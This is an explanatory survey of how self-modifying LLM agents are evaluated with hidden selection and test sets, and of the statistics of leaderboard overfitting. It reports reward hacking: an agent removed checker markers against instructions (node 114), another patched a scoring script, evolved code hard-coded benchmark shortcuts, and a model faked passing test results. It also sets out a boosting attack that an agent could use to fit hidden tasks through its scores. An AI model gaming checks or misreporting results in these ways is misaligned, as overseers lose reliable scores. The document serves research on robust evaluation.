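# Hiding Evaluation Tasks from a Self-Modifying Agent While Showing It the Scores

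## How a self-modifying agent is scored, and what is kept from it

A self-modifying agent is a program, built around a large language model, that edits its own code or instructions to produce new versions of itself. In most such systems, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, and the agent changes its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

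Most rewrites do harm, though. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the process used for nothing else. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the version they would have replaced.

The system needs a test that separates good rewrites of the agent from bad ones. However, a rewrite can raise the score on any such test without making the agent better at what the test is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. A common safeguard is to show the rewriting agent one overall score from a set of held-out tasks and hide the tasks, the grading code and the run records.

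### The loop

The system has two roles. The task agent is the version under test while it solves tasks. The meta-agent is the part or stage that reads past results and writes the next version; papers also call it the proposer, optimizer or evolver. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts both roles into a single editable program, so the meta-agent can rewrite itself along with the task agent.

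Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the simplest case in a 2026 blog post. A coding agent edits its own code, runs a test suite, keeps whichever version passes more tests, and repeats.

1. The current version attempts each task in a set. A task might be a software repository with a bug to fix.
2. A grading program scores every attempt. The system stores the scores along with the run records, which log what the model wrote, which tools it called and what came back.
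3. The meta-agent reads the stored code, scores and records, forms a guess about what went wrong, and writes a changed version.
4. The new version attempts the tasks, and the grading program scores it in turn.
5. A rule keeps the new version or drops it.

The score in step 4 is usually a scalar, one number for the whole task set. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the mean reward, S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n, where n is the number of tasks and each r is the reward for one run. If every task is pass or fail, S is the share of tasks passed.

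The rule in step 5 varies more. The simplest one replaces the old version whenever the new one scores higher. Zhang and colleagues instead archive every version that compiles, and a version's score affects how likely it is to become the parent of a later one. A version with score α gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + c), where m is the average of the three best scores so far and c is the number of working children the version already has. If m is 0.55 and neither version has children, a version that scored 0.60 has a weight of 0.62 and one that scored 0.35 has a weight of 0.12, so the weaker version can still be chosen as a parent but is about a fifth as likely to be.

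In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent can change its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The code it can edit does not include the grading program, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

### Three sets of tasks

Designing a version on some tasks and then judging it on the same tasks is an old mistake. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that calls it "testing on the training data". Duda and Hart also warned of a subtler error, "training on the testing data", in which a designer refines a classifier over many rounds, guided each time by its result on the same test. Machine learning's standard remedy is the holdout method, which keeps some of the data away from whatever does the learning.

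Evaluating a self-modifying agent requires three sets of tasks. A task's "environment contents" are its text, files, hidden tests, grading code and reference answers, along with the records of runs on it.

The search set contains tasks that the meta-agent may read, along with their run records, while it designs changes. The selection set, which many papers call the validation set, contains held-out tasks whose contents stay hidden, but the score on them decides which version is kept. The final test set influences neither design nor selection, and the researchers score the agent on it only after the loop has ended.

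| What the meta-agent sees | Search set | Selection set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task contents | Yes | No | No |
| Result on each task | Yes | No | No |
| Run records | Yes | No | No |
| Mean score | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the strict form, and Ding and colleagues used it when they added a selection set to Lee and colleagues' system. Other systems show the agent more about the selection tasks. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) draws 110 search tasks, 50 selection tasks and 108 final test tasks from a pool of real software issues. Its meta-agent never sees the content of a selection task or the record of a run on one, but it does get the accuracy of every round so far and the identifiers of the selection tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose agents answer questions about videos, reports whether each selection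 question was answered correctly, under an opaque identifier, with counts of model calls, tool calls and frames viewed.

Some systems have no selection set. Zhang and colleagues made one for only two of their four domains, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, because they considered agents that imitate human judgments more likely to overfit the search tasks. For coding and robot training, they used the search score to choose parents.

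### Why show some tasks and hide others

Hiding every task would be the cautious choice, but the agent would improve much less. In Lee and colleagues' text classification experiments, a meta-agent that could read earlier versions' code and scores, but no run records, produced versions with a median accuracy of 34.6 percent and a best of 41.3 percent. Adding machine-written summaries of the runs barely changed the median (34.9 percent). With the full run records, the median rose to 50.0 percent and the best to 56.7 percent. A low score shows that a version is bad, but a run record may also show why, for instance that the version dropped the relevant example from memory at the third step.

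The same access can lead to overfitting. A version overfits when it does well on the tasks that shaped it by relying on features that other tasks lack. Iacob and colleagues compare the agent to a student who studies only for one exam. The crudest form of overfitting is a memorised answer, but more often it is a rule that relies on such features.

Ding and colleagues found several such rules in the code that meta-agents wrote. The LiveMath benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option saying this was always the right answer. Three systems found the pattern, and one of them wrote a few lines of code that searched for the phrase and returned that option without calling the language model. A subtler rule appeared on a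 set of software repairs, where an evolved harness warned the task agent whenever its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. Successful fixes in the search set had been short. The rule is sensible advice for small bugs, but it does damage on a repair that needs forty lines.

Both rules improve the search score, but that score alone cannot distinguish them from a change that would help on any task. The meta-agent's own opinion is of little use because it wrote them after reading the runs. Wang and colleagues say they report selection results to the meta-agent because search accuracy cannot show how well an edit generalises once the meta-agent has read every search run.

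One could grant all this and still ask whether hiding the contents of the selection set matters, as long as a separate set exists. Lin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They held the loop fixed and varied only what the meta-agent could see of the selection questions, in three steps:

- whether each answer was right, plus the behavioural counts;
- the question text, answer options and run records as well;
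- the video frames on top of that.

They then compared each version's selection score with its score on held-out questions. The average gap was 2.0 points with the least access and 3.2 points with the most. Harnesses that people had written without seeing the data showed no gap.

With the least access, a version one point ahead on the selection set was on average 0.54 points ahead on held-out questions, compared with 0.30 points with full access. The noise in the scores hardly changed, so Lin and colleagues attributed the drop to versions fitting the particular questions in the selection set. Meta-agents that could read the question text also quoted it in their code more often than chance would predict, mostly in comments recording which case had prompted a change.

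Even perfectly hidden evaluation tasks can't expose every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) separates shortcuts specific to a task from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. Held-out tasks expose the first kind, because the search score rises and the held-out score does not. A benchmark-wide shortcut raises both scores. For example, the LiveMath option also appears in 53 of the 124 final test questions and is correct in all of them. This limit is consistent with the mixed results Ding and colleagues got when they let a hidden score choose the version, which did better on fresh tasks in some settings and worse in others.

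### Reading a task to solve it, and reading it to design

The task agent sees the selection tasks every time the system scores it, because no version can repair a program without opening its files or answer a question without reading it.

The safeguard restricts when the agent can read the selection data. Lin and colleagues allow run-time access, in which the task agent reads the data while working on a task, but forbid design-time access, in which the meta-agent reads it while writing the next version. The harness processes the selection videos and questions as it runs, and a deny list on all of the meta-agent's tools stops the meta-agent from opening them. For a self-modifying agent, hiding the selection set means that nothing from those runs except the permitted score may reach the stage that writes new code.

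An agent can retain evaluation tasks by writing files and keeping notes, whereas an ordinary image classifier labels a test picture and retains nothing. In many designs, the code that solves tasks also later rewrites the agent. In *SelfSearch* (2026), one implementation does both jobs, and each new episode can read the stored records of earlier ones. If one of those records came from a selection task, the next design stage could read the question.

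The versions themselves can also carry information forward, even without bad intent. While improving themselves, Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote a performance tracker that appended each generation's results to a file. They also built a persistent memory in which one generation left advice for the next, such as which version had the best balance and which change had overcorrected. These additions were useful and proper, but a few similar lines of code would save the text of every task a version attempts, and a programmer debugging a difficult agent might well add them. Files left in the workspace, notes in memory, error messages and the log itself are all possible leakage channels, routes by which information about the selection set reaches the meta-agent or the versions it writes.

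System builders put up two kinds of barrier. The first keeps the answers from the task agent while it works. For example, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a set-up that places reference answers and grading tests in the environment only after the agent has finished. The second keeps information about a run out of the next round of design. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve harnesses, has only the first barrier for its validation tasks. Each run gets a fixed copy of the harness, a view of the task without answers or scoring fields, and a fresh workspace with no notes from other runs, but the meta-agent may read the validation runs and even the expected answers. The validation score is therefore in effect a search score, and only the held-out tasks, which the researchers run after freezing the chosen harness, can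 serve as a check.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even if both barriers hold and nothing leaks, the winning version's selection score is not a fair estimate of how good that version is, because the system picked it for having a high score.

Suppose a version has a true pass rate of 50 percent, meaning it would pass half of an endless supply of similar tasks. Its score on a selection set of 100 pass/fail tasks will typically differ from 50 percent by about one standard error, which is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. If the meta-agent produces 100 equally good versions whose scores vary independently, the best score will be well above 50 percent by chance. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5 percent. Its expected score on 100 fresh tasks is still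 50 percent.

No version has cheated or learned anything about the tasks, so the 12.5 points come entirely from picking the highest score. Inflation is smaller with fewer versions. The winner would average about 59 percent with 16 versions and about 55 percent with four. More tasks also reduce it, and using 400 would halve the standard error and lower the winner's average among 100 versions to about 56 percent.

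Real loops differ from this example in ways that mostly reduce the excess. Versions descend from one another and tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the chance errors in their scores are partly shared. If half of the variance in the scores were common to all 100 versions, the excess would fall from 12.5 points to about 9. Versions also differ in real quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang found that with 16 selection questions, between 1 and 51 percent of the winning rewrite's lead over its own generation's average remained on held-out questions. After a full run, the final version's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

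Those runs scored successive generations on the same questions. This is adaptive reuse, which means scoring new versions on the same hidden tasks after earlier scores on those tasks have shaped the versions. It can add to the excess, because a long enough series of scores reveals something about the tasks.

The inflation also distorts selection while the loop is still running. Each new version has to beat the current best version's score, which includes some luck, and Lin and colleagues estimate this disadvantage at roughly one point in their baseline system. Of that system's discarded versions that they later tested on held-out questions, 37 percent did better than the version that had beaten them.

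This is why a third set is necessary. Hardt and Recht describe the same arrangement at Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. One secret set ranks the entrants on a public leaderboard during the contest, and a separate secret set, unused until the contest closes, decides the winner. The final test set has to stay out of every decision, including the last one. If a team compares three finished agents on it and publishes the best score, that score is biased upward because the team has used the set for selection. Lin and colleagues kept their final set separate, so they could measure the remaining gap between selection and final scores. After they had hidden the question content and reorganised the search to make each comparison more reliable, the versions they selected still scored on average 3.08 points higher on the selection set than on the final one, down from 4.95.

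## The Darwin Gödel Machine: hiding the grading code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove that in practice about an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Hyperagents builds on directly. In a side experiment, they hid the scoring code from the agent, and one rewritten version still got a perfect score without fixing the problem the score was supposed to measure.

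### Rewriting by benchmark score

The system begins with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran it separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a version of the agent passes a task if its patch makes the project's tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages.

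Each of the 80 iterations starts by choosing a parent from the archive. The weighting is nearly the same as the one given above for Hyperagents, but the midpoint stays at 50 percent instead of moving with the best scores so far. A version that passes half of its tasks therefore has about ten times the weight of one that passes a fifth, if neither has children yet. A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of one of the parent's failed attempts and proposes a general improvement, worded like a feature request on a software project. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

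Each child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that passes over 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140. The archive keeps every child that can still edit a codebase, however low its score. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run met that condition.

The pass rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 percent on the Polyglot subset. Some of the useful changes were mundane, such as viewing a range of lines instead of the whole file, or replacing one string instead of overwriting the file. The archive mattered a good deal. When the researchers always continued from the latest working version, the system reached only 23 percent on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. Always branching from the best version gave 39.7 percent on SWE-bench and 30 percent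 on Polyglot.

These runs used only a search set. The same tasks supplied the failures that o1 read, the scores used to pick parents, and the headline results, so the headline results are probably too high. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best version scored 30.7 percent and the starting agent 14.2 percent, a gain of 16.5 points. The gain on the tasks that guided the search was 24 points.

Most of the improvement did carry over, and there is other evidence that it was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although its evolution used no Polyglot tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it passed 59.5 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot is less convincing. It beat the starting agent by 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet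 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also count these gains as evidence of generality, but the standard error of a score on a couple of hundred tasks is about three points.

### What the rewriting step could read

In the main experiments, the step that designed each change could read nearly everything. For SWE-bench, the prompt to o1 contained the agent's source code and, for a task it had failed:

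- the log of the attempt;
- the bug report;
- the patch that the agent had submitted;
- the benchmark's private tests for that bug;
- the output of those tests.

The task agent never saw the private tests while it worked, but they were open at design time.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could easily score well under this arrangement by hard-coding the solutions. They relied on three safeguards. The prompt asked for improvements that were not specific to any bug report or repository. The coding agent that made the edit received o1's proposal worded as a general feature request, so a solution would have had to remain in the text after that rewording. The researchers also read through the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised tests.

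This kind of inspection will catch a pasted answer, but it would probably have missed the warning about long patches that Ding and colleagues found in an evolved harness, because that warning looks like good engineering.

### The tool-use experiment

When its context contained a long history of tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling tools and wrote the calls and their results as ordinary text. In one log, it pretended to run six tests on Django, a web framework, and wrote that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds and that this speed was expected. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, reports in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented results stayed in the context and the agent later treated them as evidence that its code had passed.

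Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of eliminating this behaviour, which they call tool-use hallucination. They ran the same loop for 150 iterations on SWE-bench, but changed the score and cut the evaluation to three tasks per version.

The new score has two parts for each task. The first is worth up to one point and depends on whether the log contains a hallucinated tool call. If the log contains none, the agent can earn up to one more point for using a tool in every call to the model. The final score is the average over the three tasks, so the maximum is 2.0.

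To detect hallucinations, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the record whenever it ran a tool. The checker then searched the model's own text for those markers. Only the code should write them, so if they appear in the model's text, the model has imitated the record of a tool call without making one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes hiding the checking functions from the coding agent while it modified itself. The paper reports that "objective hacking", its term for reward hacking, happened more often when the functions were not hidden.

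That one-sentence report is the paper's only evidence that hiding the checker helped. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for either condition and do not say how many runs they made with the functions visible, so readers can't tell from this experiment how much gaming the hiding prevented or whether the difference would appear again in a repeat. The finding is still plausible, since an agent that can read a checker can write code aimed at it.

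The choice of three tasks is another weakness. The researchers reasoned that a version which hallucinates on one task will probably hallucinate on others, so a few tasks give a reliable signal. If hallucination is more erratic, a version could produce clean logs by luck. A version that hallucinated on half of all tasks, independently on each task, would have a one in eight chance of not hallucinating on any of the three. Among 150 such versions, about 19 would appear to be fixed.

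### Node 96 and node 114

The researchers number each version as a node in the tree of descendants, and they describe two in detail.

Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls so the agent could tell more reliably when a call had not happened. Later versions tried several remedies, including deleting a hallucinated call from the model's output once the code had established that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 dealt with hallucination to some extent and did not hack the objective.

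The judgement seems right, though the remedy is closer to gaming the checker than it may appear. Deleting the hallucinated text also removes what the checker looks for, and the model still hallucinates. But node 96 deletes only calls that are false according to its own records, and the score rose because this made the problem smaller by keeping the invented results out of the agent's context, where they did the damage.

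Node 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which the agent had been instructed not to change. The old code wrote each tool's name, input and result under a special marker. The new code wrote them to an ordinary structured record, and the agent explained in a comment that it used a structured format instead of text markers. The model could still hallucinate tool calls, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the checker found nothing.

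A programmer who didn't know about the checker might well approve that edit as a cleanup, since it keeps all the information about real calls. The code doesn't show whether the model meant to stop the checker from working, and the score is the same either way.

Hiding the checking functions did not prevent this, because node 114 changed their input without needing to read or alter the functions themselves. The markers came from the agent's own code, which the agent was free to rewrite. Hiding a grader does not make it reliable if the agent can tamper with its input. The instruction to leave the markers alone may even have undermined the secrecy by revealing that they mattered. But without the instruction, the agent could have broken the checker by accident.

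This half of the experiment is much better documented than the claim about how often the failure occurs. The researchers published the code change, the score and the instruction the change violated. One case is enough to establish that hiding the checker is insufficient, but not to estimate how common the failure is. Sakana AI says only that the system offered real solutions "in many instances" and removed the markers "in some cases".

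The researchers could not have caught node 114 from its score, and a rule that kept the highest-scoring version would have chosen it over node 96. They caught it because the archive records every change, which let them trace what each version had altered. Sakana AI calls this case easy to detect and says that preventing such attempts needs more work.

The obvious repair is to have the evaluator, rather than the agent's code, record tool calls. Ordinary SWE-bench grading already works similarly, because the benchmark's tests run on the submitted patch and the agent does not write the result. Tampering can also be more direct than node 114's. A rewritten agent in AIDE², for example, patched a scoring script. The Meta-Agent Challenge puts the evaluation service in a separate container to guard against such tampering.

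### Hyperagents: more to edit, with a test set held back

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed failures using a fixed prompt that the researchers had written for coding. *Hyperagents* removes that step. Zhang and colleagues give the meta-agent a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. The meta-agent can browse those results freely through a shell, and it can rewrite its procedure for doing so.

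Because the agent has that much freedom, what it can learn about the tasks depends on which results the researchers store where it can read them. They make the evaluations on the search tasks available and hide the test tasks from both the task agent and the meta-agent.

| Domain | Search tasks | Selection tasks | Final test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding | 60 | none | 165 |
| Predicting paper acceptance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
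| Designing robot rewards | 6 | none | 6 |
| Grading olympiad proofs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The robot figures count repeated attempts at one task, and the test task differs from the training task. During the search, the agent writes a reward function (the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns) that teaches a four-legged robot to walk forward. In the test, it must write one that makes the robot raise its body as high off the ground as possible. A reward that produces walking does not produce jumping, so memorising the training answer would not help.

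Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and the task data outside the agent's reach partly to prevent evaluation gaming. The form of the tasks also helps, because the evaluator compares an accept-or-reject decision with the conference's actual decision, compares a grade with an expert's, or runs the submitted code and measures the result. None of these scores depends on a log that the agent writes about its own conduct, so node 114's trick would not have worked. The researchers caution that withholding the test tasks "prevents direct test leakage but does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy".

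In a separate trial, the agent could edit the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. This gives a version some influence over how its own score affects selection. In every run, the agent soon came up with variants of a standard formula for balancing strong candidates against neglected ones. The average test score over paper acceptance and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but the differences were within the noise. There was no sign that the agent needed control of the selection rule to improve.

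The gains in the main experiments largely held on the test tasks. Each figure below is the median of five runs.

- On Polyglot, the pass rate went from 14 to 34 percent on the search tasks and from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the test tasks, a gain of 20 points against 18.
- On paper acceptance, test accuracy went from 0 to 71 percent. The zero is misleading, because the first version simply failed to answer in the required format. A version that accepted 99 percent of papers was right about half the time, so the fairer comparison is with an existing AI reviewer, which scored 63 percent.
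- On robot rewards, the test score went from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a reward function that directly optimises the measured quantity.

For proof grading, Zhang and colleagues started from a published grader and raised its accuracy from 67 to 70 percent on the test tasks and from 56.1 to 60.1 percent on the full benchmark.

A later re-run found a smaller coding gain. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) used the released code as the baseline for their own method and ran it five times for 40 generations, half as many as in the original experiment. The starting agent passed 16.27 percent of 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, and the median gain was 5.42 points, compared with 18 points in the original test. The shorter run probably explains part of the difference, and the starting agent was also stronger. In the median run, only two of the 40 generations passed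 enough of the ten preliminary tasks to reach the full evaluation, so the search had few good candidates to choose from.

It is also unclear how much the held-out Polyglot tasks differ from the search tasks. The benchmark sets the same exercise in several languages, and the 60 search tasks in *Hyperagents* include one called "wordy" in four languages, so some test tasks are probably translations of search tasks. This could matter for an edit that Xie and colleagues describe. In one run of their own system, a version that led to the best agent learned to preserve spaces in exercises that transpose text. The search tasks in *Hyperagents* include a transposition exercise in Go. If the held-out tasks contain the same exercise in another language, a fix made for the search task will raise the test score too.

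## The Ladder leaderboard: what a single repeated score gives away

Node 114 got past a hidden checker by changing the checker's input. Suppose an evaluator blocks that route and all similar ones. The tasks, grading code and run records stay hidden, no version can access the evaluator's files, and the meta-agent receives one score for each version it submits. Each score still depends on the hidden tasks, so a long enough series of scores lets a designer fit the tasks without reading them.

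Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis, in which someone asks many questions of one data set and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Much of the theory dates from 2014 and 2015, when its obvious application was machine learning competitions, in which people submit predictions and watch a leaderboard. The same mathematics applies when the entrant is a program that rewrites itself.

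### Why the usual error bounds fail

In the simplest case, a designer settles on a version before the evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs the version on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured pass rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). With 100 tasks, the two are within 13.6 percentage points of each other with at least 95 percent probability.

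If the designer fixes k versions in advance, the chance that at least one falls outside the margin is at most k times the chance for a single version. The margin is 20.4 points for 100 versions and only 29.6 for a million, because it depends on k only through its logarithm. The margin covers all the versions at once, so it already allows for the selection bias from picking the highest score.

These figures assume that each version is written independently of the hidden tasks. That assumption fails if the meta-agent reads the first version's score before it writes the second, because different tasks might have led to a different score and a different second version. Hoeffding's inequality then does not cover the second version's score on those tasks.

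The damage can be large even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier could beat 50 percent accuracy on new examples except by luck. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated with it in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out examples. Each check was sensible, but together they selected measurements that matched the held-out labels by luck.

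### Counting the possible histories

How bad this can get depends on how much the evaluator sends back. A reply that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits. For 100 pass/fail tasks:

- A list of the result on each task has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or 100 bits.
- The mean has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100 passes, or about 6.7 bits.
- An accept-or-reject answer has two, or 1 bit.

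Reporting several scores per version would reveal an amount of information between that of the mean and that of the full list of task results. These amounts are maximums, and real replies usually carry less. Random guesses on 100 yes-or-no tasks nearly always score between 35 and 65, and in that case the mean carries about 4.4 bits. If a rule accepts one version in ten, each accept-or-reject answer carries about half a bit.

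Hardt and Recht use a tree to illustrate the step from bits to an error bound. If everything about the meta-agent is fixed except the replies it receives, its first version is set, each possible reply leads to one particular second version, and so on. The hidden tasks determine which path the process takes through the tree, but not the tree itself. One can therefore treat every version in the tree as if the designer had fixed it in advance, and apply a union bound over all of them. In Dwork and colleagues' general form, if a bad event has probability at most β under every fixed history of replies, its probability under adaptive choice is at most β times the number of possible histories.

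Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, write the resulting margin as

ε = √(ln(2H/δ) / 2n)

where H is the number of possible histories and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ at 5 percent, this is how far the score of a version written after ten rounds of feedback could be from its true pass rate:

| Reply in each round | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
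|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Accept or reject | 23 points | 2.3 points |
| Mean score | 50 points | 6.9 points |
| Result on each task | no useful limit | no useful limit |

Ten exact means on 100 tasks are enough to make the guarantee useless, because the margin is then 50 points. If the reply gives task-by-task results, a bigger set does not help, because the reply grows with the set. A single such reply allows a gap of about 59 points however many tasks there are.

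### The boosting attack

These margins hold against the worst possible designer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a real procedure, the boosting attack, that comes near them.

An attacker submits answers to 100 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are hidden coin flips, and sees only the score of each submission. Nobody can average better than 50 percent on fresh questions of this kind.

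1. Submit 100 sets of random answers and note the 100 scores.
2. Keep each set that scored 50 or more. In each set that scored less, flip every answer.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the 100 sets, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the low-scoring sets. Another version flips them instead, so it uses every set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives reference code for this version, along with a proof.

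The number of correct answers in a random set has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and its average distance from 50 is 5 × √(2/π), or about 4. After step 2, a typical set therefore has about 54 correct answers. On any one question, each of the 100 votes is right with a probability of about 0.54, so the number of right votes has a mean of about 54 and a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 50 votes are right. That threshold is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so this happens about 21 percent of the time. The final submission scores about 79 percent on the hidden questions, while its true accuracy is 50 percent.

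For k sets and n questions, the expected score is Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score depends on the ratio of submissions to questions. With 100 questions, 10 sets give about 60 percent and 400 sets give about 94 percent. With 10,000 questions, 100 sets give only about 53 percent.

Step 2 uses only whether a score is at least 50. If the evaluator reported only that, as a yes or no, it would send one bit each time, and the attack would work just as well.

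A self-modifying agent could run the attack without seeing any of the questions. The meta-agent would write code that turns the text of any question into a fixed but arbitrary yes or no, for instance by computing a hash (a scrambled number derived from the text). A hundred different hashes would give a hundred sets of answers, and the last version of the agent would answer by majority vote among them. The attack suits tasks with few possible answers. It would fail on software repair, because a random patch almost never passes and flipping a bad patch does not produce a good one.

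A milder form of the attack can happen unintentionally. Suppose a meta-agent tries 40 small changes to a prompt, and each affects only which borderline tasks pass. It keeps the 20 that happened to raise the score and combines them in the next version. To the extent that the lucky passes survive the combination, the score rises for the same reason as in the attack.

### The Ladder

When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle protected its public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often entrants could submit and, to some extent, by rounding scores. It rounded them to five decimal places, far finer than the chance variation in a score on any realistic test set, so the rounding did nothing to stop the attack.

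Their alternative, the Ladder, changes when a submitter learns anything. Blum and Hardt state it for error rates, but in terms of scores it works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, say 5 points.
2. The evaluator scores each new submission privately.
3. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than the margin, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, reports it, and records it as the new best.
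4. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best.

A submitter who fails to improve clearly gets no new number, and cannot tell a near miss from a disaster.

This leaves the boosting attack with little information because each new record raises the threshold, which makes the next record less likely. Among 100 sets of random answers, only about five would set a new record even if no margin were required, so the attacker gets only a handful of informative votes.

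With a margin of 5 points, the reported best score can take 21 values and never goes down. That allows about 3 × 10²² possible score histories over 100 rounds, which can hold at most about 75 bits of information. Reporting the exact mean score on 100 tasks in each round could give away up to 666 bits.

The Ladder estimates only the quality of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported best score and the true quality of the best submission at that point. They chose this narrower goal to avoid a limit from earlier work, which showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers to many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions.

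With k submissions and n hidden examples, the Ladder's leaderboard error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For ordinary score reporting, the boosting attack forces an error of at least the order of √(k/n). The Ladder's error bound therefore depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get below the order of √(log(k)/n), even when all the submissions are fixed in advance.

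The size of the hidden set still matters a great deal. For a version written after 100 rounds with a 5-point margin, the history count bounds the Ladder's gap at about 5 points on 10,000 tasks, compared with 22 for exact means. On 100 tasks the Ladder's bound is 53 points, which is no protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the hidden set is small, so the problem is not just a loose bound.

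A fixed margin is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and requires the gain to exceed one standard error of the difference. They ran the boosting attack against this version with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

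They then replayed a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and a public leaderboard scored on 3,600 examples. The Ladder's rankings hardly differed from Kaggle's. In the top ten, two teams swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, and the differences between most of those teams were not statistically significant. The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in real contests, because this contest had hardly any overfitting.

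### Adding noise

Two years later Hardt found a way around the Ladder. The attacker needs some questions whose answers it already knows. It answers many of these wrong at first and corrects a few more with each submission, which raises the score just enough to keep every new set of random answers near the threshold, so the leaderboard keeps giving feedback. Hardt proved that any leaderboard whose reports stay close to the real score, including the Ladder, has a worst-case error of at least about n^(−1/3).

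His remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported value, which reduces the error to about n^(−0.4). In his simulations, the attack mostly failed when the noise had three times the standard deviation of a random guesser's score. That is 1.5 points of noise on 10,000 questions, which an organiser could tolerate, but 15 points on 100 questions, which is larger than most real improvements.

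Dwork and colleagues had already used noise in a more general tool, the reusable holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, is for an analyst who can study a training set freely and check findings against a holdout set. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout computes the value on both sets.

- If the two values agree to within a threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst, who could compute that number alone, learns only that the holdout set agrees.
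- If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

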